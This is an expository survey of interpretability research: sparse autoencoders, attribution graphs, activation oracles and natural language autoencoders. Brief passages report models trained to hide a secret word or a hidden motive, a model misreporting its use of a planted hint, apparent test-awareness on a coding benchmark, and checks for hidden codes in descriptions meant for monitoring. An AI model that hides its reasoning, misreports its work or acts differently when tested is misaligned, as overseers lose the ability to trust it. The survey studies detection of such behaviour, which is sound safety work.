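The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a case small enough to check by hand. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to encode whether a text is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it is about law. The layer can give each feature a direction, with 120 degrees between any two:

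$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{French}} = (1,\ 0), \quad \mathbf{w}_{\text{dog}} = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad \mathbf{w}_{\text{law}} = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

Each pair lists a feature's effects on the first and second neurons, in that order. All three features change the first neuron's activation, so no single label fits that neuron.

We can read a feature back by multiplying the activations by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A French text with neither of the other features has the activations (1, 0), which give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0, and researchers call this kind of error "interference". Since a text can't mention a dog to a negative degree, the next layer can treat negative readings as 0, which makes all three correct.

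If a French text mentions a dog, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features appear at half strength. If the text has all three features, the directions cancel out and the activations are (0, 0), the same as for a text with none of them. Such overlaps are rare because most features are absent from most texts. If each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so the layer can represent a third feature with few errors.

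Neurons can be hard to interpret even without superposition. If two features have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both features, although the features don't interfere with each other. Rotating the axes separates them. Geiger and colleagues used this method to find a variable that no group of units encoded. When there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

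### Looking for a concept one already has

Probes avoid the problem by looking for a direction and ignoring the neurons. A related method, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, also checks whether the direction affects the answer. To find out whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, researchers collect pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and fit a linear classifier that separates their activations. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, $\mathbf{v}$, is the concept activation vector for "striped". For each zebra picture, with activations $\mathbf{h}$, they then check whether a small step along $\mathbf{v}$ would raise the network's zebra score $s$:

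$$\nabla s(\mathbf{h}) \cdot \mathbf{v} > 0.$$

If this holds for nearly all zebra pictures, and vectors made from random sets of pictures don't give the same result, the classifier is probably sensitive to stripes.

Both methods need labelled examples, so they find only concepts that a researcher has thought of in advance, such as stripes, which are an obvious guess for zebras.

### Learning a dictionary

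A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, in which most entries should be zero:

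$$\mathbf{z} = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}).$$

Each entry $z_j$ belongs to one direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ in a learned dictionary. A decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up these directions, each multiplied by its entry:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce the average of

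$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to the strength of each active entry.

Suppose the dictionary holds the three directions for French, dogs and law, both $\mathbf{b}$ terms are zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. If a text mentions dogs at strength 2, its activations are (−1, 1.73). An encoder that uses the same three directions gives (0, 2, 0), which rebuilds the activations exactly, so the loss is $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$. A dictionary with directions along the neurons' axes could also rebuild them exactly, but it would need two entries, with strengths 1 and 1.73, for a loss of 0.27. The penalty therefore makes the loss lower for directions that match the features.

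The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the entries. Lowering the dog entry from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training settles on 1.95. Many newer versions drop the penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest entries.

Real dictionaries are much larger. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues turned 2,304 activations into 73,728 entries, with 80 to 320 active at a time. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

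### How a feature gets its name

Each feature in a dictionary starts with only a number, so researchers name it by looking for what the examples that activate it most strongly have in common. A dictionary typically has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE*, a 2026 paper on failures in this naming process. That is too many to inspect by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. In *C2R* (2026), a model wrote a label for each feature from 15 excerpts of text. A second model then received only the label and 15 new excerpts, and predicted which of them would activate the feature. More accurate predictions gave the label a higher score.

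As Räz's aeroplane example showed, several labels may fit the examples that activate a feature most strongly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore chose examples from the whole range of activation strengths. Its tests also included excerpts that activated a feature with a similar direction but not the one being labelled, so a label had to distinguish between the two.

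People can also find patterns where the network has no feature. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, who showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 82% of the sets chosen using random directions and 14% of random sets of sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the top sentences for almost any direction will have something in common. One neuron received three confident but incompatible descriptions when the sentences came from three different collections.

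Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested labels for neurons in image classifiers by generating new pictures from each label. The highest-scoring pictures for one neuron suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". New pictures of curly coats activated the neuron 98% of the time, but those of beards did so only 26% of the time. In the main comparison, pictures generated from earlier methods' labels activated the matching neurons 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 86% for the new method's labels. Part of this advantage is expected, because the new method uses the same kind of test to reject labels.

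A label may also describe every strong example correctly but miss cases where the feature should be active and isn't. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature was active for words beginning with S but not for "short", because a separate feature for "short" also encoded its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this by favoring lower total strength. If "begins with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions and are both present at strength 1, two separate entries have a total strength of 2, while one entry that combines the directions can rebuild the same activations at a strength of 1.41. This effect, called absorption, makes dictionaries unreliable for checking that a concept is absent.

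An accurate label may not predict what a feature does. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested this with groups of features that were activated most strongly by similar examples but had different effects. A language model had to guess which feature in each group would steer a given response. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from the examples alone. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the features' connections to later features and the words each feature directly promotes. There were only ten groups, but the result suggests that it is hard to predict a feature's effect from examples of what activates it.

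Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, reports a related problem in GPT-2, on sentences like "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". Some features responded strongly to one name. Removing one of them weakened the model's preference for that name, but removing fifteen at once still left 98% of the answers correct. When the wording or the names changed, the features had much weaker effects, even where they still responded to the same things. A monitor that tracked only whether the features were active would have missed this drop in their effects.

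### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs to trace how a network gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't explain. In their best-known example, a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Amodei's summary, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

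The model might instead have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin. To check, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated "California" features in their place. The question still mentioned Dallas, but the model answered "Sacramento". As in the swap test for simpler computations, the explanation had predicted a specific wrong answer, which is strong evidence that the model uses the concept of the state as an intermediate step.

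The graph itself comes from a substitute model. Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model has a block of neurons that processes every token separately. Researchers train a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the block's output from its input with a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. Researchers then build a graph for a single prompt:

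1. They replace the blocks with the transcoder and add error terms to make up any difference from the original outputs.
2. They fix the attention weights at their values from the original run, so that the effects of earlier features on a later one simply add up.
3. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and remove the weakest contributions.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this substitute behaves exactly like the original, but only on the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, without the error terms the substitute's top prediction matches the original's on only about 50% of prompts. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic published the method, warns that the substitute may also use different mechanisms from the original. The graph is therefore best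 treated as a hypothesis, which the swap to California tests.

A graph built with fixed attention weights doesn't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. This omission is serious for abstract relations. Attention heads carry out most of the three-stage mechanism for ABA, so such a graph would leave much of that mechanism unexplained.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* found that an independently built cross-layer transcoder could also uncover structure in a model with little human guidance. But the results hinted that different substitutes may divide the same computation differently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced computations through the original neurons and found that the neurons were as sparse a set of parts as autoencoder features. So a short list of neurons may be enough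 to trace a computation, even though superposition can make a neuron hard to label.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

If dictionaries contain the concepts a network uses, they should help with practical tasks. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, tested this by trying to detect harmful requests. They trained detectors on requests disguised in some ways and tested them on requests disguised in others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new disguises. The best single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse on new disguises.

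Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap, so the choice of training data explained some of it. But a linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations also did worse than one trained on the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information. The team moved most of its effort to other methods, though it kept autoencoders for exploration and debugging.

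Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features help a probe under conditions such as scarce data, wrong labels or a change in the type of text. In every condition, logistic regression on the raw activations did better on average, although the features did better on some individual datasets. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash and Josh call these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones.

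*AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared ways of steering a model towards a chosen concept. Its score, from 0 to 2, combines fluency, following the instructions and including the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, adding a difference-of-averages direction scored 0.239, and amplifying an autoencoder feature scored 0.165. Autoencoder features were also worse at detecting 500 named concepts than methods trained on a small number of labelled examples.

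Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that *AxBench* underestimated autoencoders by relying on automatic labels. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the features, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of retraining, though still worse than prompting. The dictionary evidently contained useful features that the automatic labels had failed to identify. But much of the method's appeal was that it needed no labelled examples, and this approach loses that advantage.

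### Are the features really the network's?

The largest dictionaries may not be lists of a network's own concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% appeared in both runs. A complete list of the model's concepts should not depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations.

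This figure may exaggerate the problem. When dictionaries for GPT-2 had only 3,072 features, 94% of the features in one had a close match in another. Shi and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which features that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word, while the others mostly responded to rare details of wording.

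Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial activations whose true directions were known. Each activation combined about 20 of 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, and some directions appeared far more often than others. Four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common directions. Real features may be easier to recover because they are related to each other, as "beagle" is to "dog", while the artificial ones were not. Still, the result shows that rebuilding activations well is poor evidence of finding the right features.

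In a second experiment, on real language models, they kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values. These versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones on three common tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from the label | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a named concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

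The partly random versions still learned a great deal. In one, each direction could move up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which is a lot of freedom in 2,304 dimensions, and the encoder could learn when each feature should be active. So the results are stronger evidence against the tests than against dictionaries in general. In a harder test, researchers had to control how GPT-2 completes sentences like "Ben gave it to" by editing only a few features, and a dictionary with random directions did markedly worse than a trained one.

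Board games are a test case between artificial activations and ordinary language, because researchers know every fact about the board. In a network trained on chess moves, the best dictionaries scored 0.48 for how well single features matched facts about the board. Linear probes scored 0.98, and dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.11. The dictionaries captured real knowledge of chess but missed much of what a probe could read.

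Some concepts may not be single directions. In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle in the space of activations, with Sunday next to Monday. A dictionary of directions has to cover such a shape with many local features, as a row of short lines approximates a curve. When Usha Bhalla and colleagues tested dictionaries on calendar years in Llama 3.1 8B, most had separate features for decades and for final digits. Someone reading the feature labels one by one could miss that the model represents time as an ordered whole. This matters for common-sense abstractions such as number, where order is a large part of the concept.

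### Discovering unknown concepts

The main reply to these criticisms is the title of a 2025 paper by Kenny Peng and colleagues, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A probe trained on labelled examples of harmful requests has an advantage at detecting such requests, but a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to label.

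In Google DeepMind's negative study, autoencoder features revealed that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have used these differences as a shortcut, so the team removed them before comparing the methods. But Smith and colleagues note that simpler methods might have found the same problem.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) used features to repair a classifier. They trained it to recognise professions from biographies in which gender always predicted the profession, so it learned to rely on gender. A person read the labels of the 67 features that most affected its answers and switched off the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. Accuracy on the group it classified least accurately rose from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random features left it at 24%. The person had to know what kind of shortcut to look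 for, but didn't need any new labelled biographies.

Developers also use dictionaries to examine how their models behave. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and several other teams tried to find it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. According to the June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), autoencoders have become valuable for investigating worrying behaviour, but even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them related to syntax or particular words.

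The same issue presents a version that averages activations over a whole turn of conversation. In one test, a model wrongly named 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the new one was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the new features as a description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for picking out the right turn from ten, at 74% compared with 95%, because they left out specific words, as one would expect of more abstract features.

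Other new versions address faults in individual features. *C2R* adds a term to the training loss that reduces absorption and the splitting of one feature into several, without significantly changing label scores. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, also reduce absorption. These improvements make labels more trustworthy, but the dictionary may still be incomplete.

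The case for discovery is sound in principle, but researchers have measured discovery much less than detection and steering. A few successful discoveries don't show how many concepts a dictionary misses. The artificial experiments are worrying because the directions missing from the dictionaries were mostly rare, and unknown concepts are probably mostly rare too.

### How much of the computation is explained?

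There is no single figure for how much of a network these methods explain. Shi and colleagues collected several published results, which measure different things:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in one layer's activations that the features reproduce | Claude 3 Sonnet | at least 65% |
| Influence on the answer that passes only through features, not error terms | An 18-layer language model | 61% |
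| Prompts for which the graph gave researchers a satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about 25% |

The last figure is the researchers' own judgement, and they said that even their successful graphs captured only a small part of the model's mechanisms. The 61% also needs careful interpretation. Transcoders that work one layer at a time scored 37% on the same model, but cross-layer features can skip layers, which shortened the average path from 3.7 steps to 2.3 and so left fewer places for an error term. On a measure based on each feature's inputs rather than whole paths, switching to cross-layer transcoders raised the score only from 78% to 80%.

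Later transcoders have reached higher scores on some models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 80% of influence passing through features in two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which sets a single limit on active features across all layers, reached 62%, compared with 58% when each layer had the same limit. Scores also rise when more features are active, but this can make the graph harder to read.

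The unexplained part includes information the model uses. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the main stream of activations from their graphs, the graphs became much worse at reproducing the model's behaviour. Researchers can find and name some of a network's concepts and, as with Texas, show that an answer depends on them, but they cannot yet produce a complete list. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no general theorem guarantees that recovered features are a model's unique and complete set of concepts.

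## Can a network's internal states be translated into plain language?

With a dictionary of features, people have to work out a model's state from a long list of separate labels. Some researchers instead train language models to describe activations in sentences. These are easy to understand, so the main doubt is whether they accurately describe the activations.

### Asking questions about an activation

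An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle by lightly retraining a copy of the model they wanted to study. The oracle's prompt contains some placeholders and an ordinary question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add a recorded activation $\mathbf{v}$ to the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$ at each placeholder:

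$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}.$$

The scaling makes the added vector exactly as long as $\mathbf{h}$, so activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples with known answers, in which they answered questions about a model's hidden instructions and yes/no questions about texts, and predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded ones. Karvonen and colleagues then tested them on models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations.

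An oracle might do well on some tests by reconstructing the text the model was reading and answering from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that this problem, called text inversion, makes oracles hard to evaluate. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about fictional people and then gave them only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". Oracles for open-weight models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for copies without oracle training. This suggests the oracles extracted a little information that wasn't in the text. Oracles also guess when they have little information, without indicating which answers are guesses.

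An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation led to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Transluce, describes a system meant to make answers traceable. An encoder scores each activation against a dictionary of 32,768 concepts and keeps only the 16 with the highest scores. A decoder, a retrained copy of the model, uses those 16 concepts to answer a question, and people can inspect the concepts behind any answer. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

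Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into stretches of 48 tokens and trained the decoder to predict the last 16 from the concepts the encoder found in the middle 16. They then trained the decoder on questions about what a model assumes about its user.

In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to name a very large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder was much more likely to reveal the hint, but it did so most reliably without the 16-concept limit, which leaves no short list to inspect.

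The same model typically refuses harmful requests by citing the user's safety. When asked whether the model was more concerned about the user or itself, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. A concept whose label mentions legal contexts was highly active in 48 of 50 cases, but this is weak support because the label also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is better for a well-known arithmetic mistake, in which the model answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Other researchers had already corrected the mistake by suppressing date-related neurons, which also supports the decoder's explanation.

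### A round trip through English

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what a model represents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need them because it is trained to reconstruct the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it represents the activation as English text instead of a list of active features.

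An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this description and outputs an estimate of the activation. It keeps only the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, and adds a final linear step that turns its own activations into the estimate.

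Unmodified copies can't do this because a model doesn't normally receive activations from a later layer as input, so training begins with a warm start. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages of text and asked it to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

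Next comes reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and becomes more likely to produce those that earn a high reward. The verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation $\mathbf{h}$, and the reconstructor turns each description into an estimate $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$. The reward for the description is

$$r = -\lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2,$$

so a better reconstruction earns more. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to get closer to the original activations.

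The reward doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty that grows as the verbaliser's word choices move away from those it made just after the warm start. They also tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

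The standard measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the reconstructor's error with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which is a squared distance of 0.5 from each. If the reconstructor produces (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), its squared error is $0.3^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.18$ each time, so the FVE is $1 - 0.18/0.5 = 0.64$. In the researchers' experiments, the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models they studied.

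### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of its own line, and translated it into plain language. The description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme.

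To test this, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other to get a direction $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$. Then they ran the model again and changed its activation at the line break to

$$\mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\frac{\boldsymbol{\Delta}}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\Delta}\rVert},$$

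where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The change succeeded about half the time, with endings such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other completions were muddled, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made that word more likely, without changing a plan. In another experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but its background instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, odd answers became much more common. This suggests that the description captured something the model used to choose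 its answer. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

Descriptions have also helped researchers find an unexpected cause of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They began to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples. This is good evidence that the descriptions are useful, because the faulty examples exist whether or not one trusts the NLA.

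NLAs also helped in an exercise where an AI auditor had to work out the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

### Invented details

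Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge many failures. The most serious is that descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model is reading. For the carrot couplet, one description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, and the writing got worse.

The verbaliser is a complete language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular phrase. An NLA reads only one layer, and it doesn't show how a model arranges its representations, such as the circle that the days of the week form. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

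To guard against errors in the descriptions, the researchers read them for themes, trust a claim more if it recurs at neighbouring tokens, and confirm it by another method. They found that claims about a text's theme were more accurate than claims about its details, and that recurring claims were more likely to be true. In one case, they gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph supported this.

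### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a state described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the list of words, in which case deleting the claim about softening bad news would not change the reconstruction score. A false claim about what the state does could score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to a similar activation.

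They contrast this with the swap from "Texas" to "California" in the Dallas question, which could have exposed a wrong explanation. Reconstruction can't expose a wrong claim about what a state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, so they recommend checking claims by other methods.

Šekrst and Geld reply that the other methods are unavailable in the cases where they matter most. For 26% of the problems in a standard coding test, descriptions indicated that Claude believed it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. More realistic test prompts tended to lower such percentages. But these results show only that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. That state might represent the prompts' artificial style rather than a belief about being tested, and there is no independent record of the model's beliefs to check this against.

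The proposed remedy is to separate claims that identify a state from claims about what the state does, and to test the second kind by editing the claim and changing the activation to match, as in the couplet experiment. This seems right, although it wouldn't remove all the ambiguity. After the edit from "reward" to "penalty", the model might have changed its answer because it held a different belief about the reward, or because the change worked like a new instruction.

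### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

A 2026 replication showed that the reconstruction score depends little on whether an NLA's claims are true. The researchers used Anthropic's code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. For one NLA, they asked Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. Claude then judged how many of each NLA's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

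| Warm start | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | Final FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False summaries | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, although the one with the ordinary warm start made about ten times as many plausible claims. Reinforcement learning also made that NLA's descriptions less plausible. The two NLAs' reconstructions were probably similar in part because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

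The replication covered one small model and used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had for that model. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 was much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes judged plausible, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the NLA trained on false summaries, so FVE is a poor guide to an NLA's accuracy.

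Training did remove some errors. In a separate run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start summary. Reinforcement learning eliminated it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that appears in every summary doesn't help reconstruct any particular activation.

### Can readers use the descriptions?

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can show whether a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the verbaliser swapped the words "cat" and "dog" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them. Every reconstruction would be the same as before, but a person reading the text would be misled.

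Denamganaï also tested what readers can learn in practice, using released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model acting as judge had to rank a true account of a conversation above fluent false ones that changed one or two claims. If $s$ is the judge's score with the real evidence and $s_0$ its score when the evidence is shuffled among conversations, the gain is

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

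The gain was 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the NLA's descriptions, compared with 92 to 100% with the transcript itself. The descriptions were much better for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from, so they seem to capture the subject of a conversation but lose most of the details.

An NLA should be most useful for finding information that isn't in the transcript. Denamganaï therefore gave the models multiple-choice questions with hints, then removed each hint to check whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is a serious failure for a method meant to reveal information missing from a model's output.

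Explanations should also help people predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict whether changes like this would affect the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone.

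The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated that this part of the prompt caused it in only 0.6% of cases. A description can therefore be accurate about what a model represents at one point and still not explain why the model acts as it does.

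Other results are more favourable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The descriptions apparently exposed knowledge that the model had but couldn't report when asked. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared models trained to hide a secret word with their original versions. Descriptions of the differences in activations revealed the word for most of the models.

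Bazzani and Mossing also made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during the last 50 training steps. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Even without this reward, the descriptions became less informative after the first 100 steps about a book's period and about the methods a model used for mathematics problems, although reconstruction kept improving. The information people want from these descriptions does not always reduce the reconstruction error.

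### A model's reports about itself

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on a model's answers about its own state, although asking would be simpler. The model might answer dishonestly, or it might infer a plausible answer from the whole conversation instead of reporting what it represented at the time.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' self-reports with concept injection, in which researchers add a direction for a concept, such as oceans, to a model's activations. They then ask the model whether it notices an injected thought and what it is about. Because the researchers chose the concept, they know the right answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Huang and colleagues report a success rate of about 20% for Opus 4. The researchers conclude that the models have a limited, functional form of introspective awareness.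 This narrow conclusion is appropriate because the test doesn't show that a model can explain its ordinary reasoning.

Injecting "oceans" also makes words about the sea more likely, so a model might name the right concept without detecting anything unusual. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reduces this problem by removing the injected direction before asking the question. The text is the same with or without the injection, so any success above chance must depend on activations left over from earlier in the conversation.

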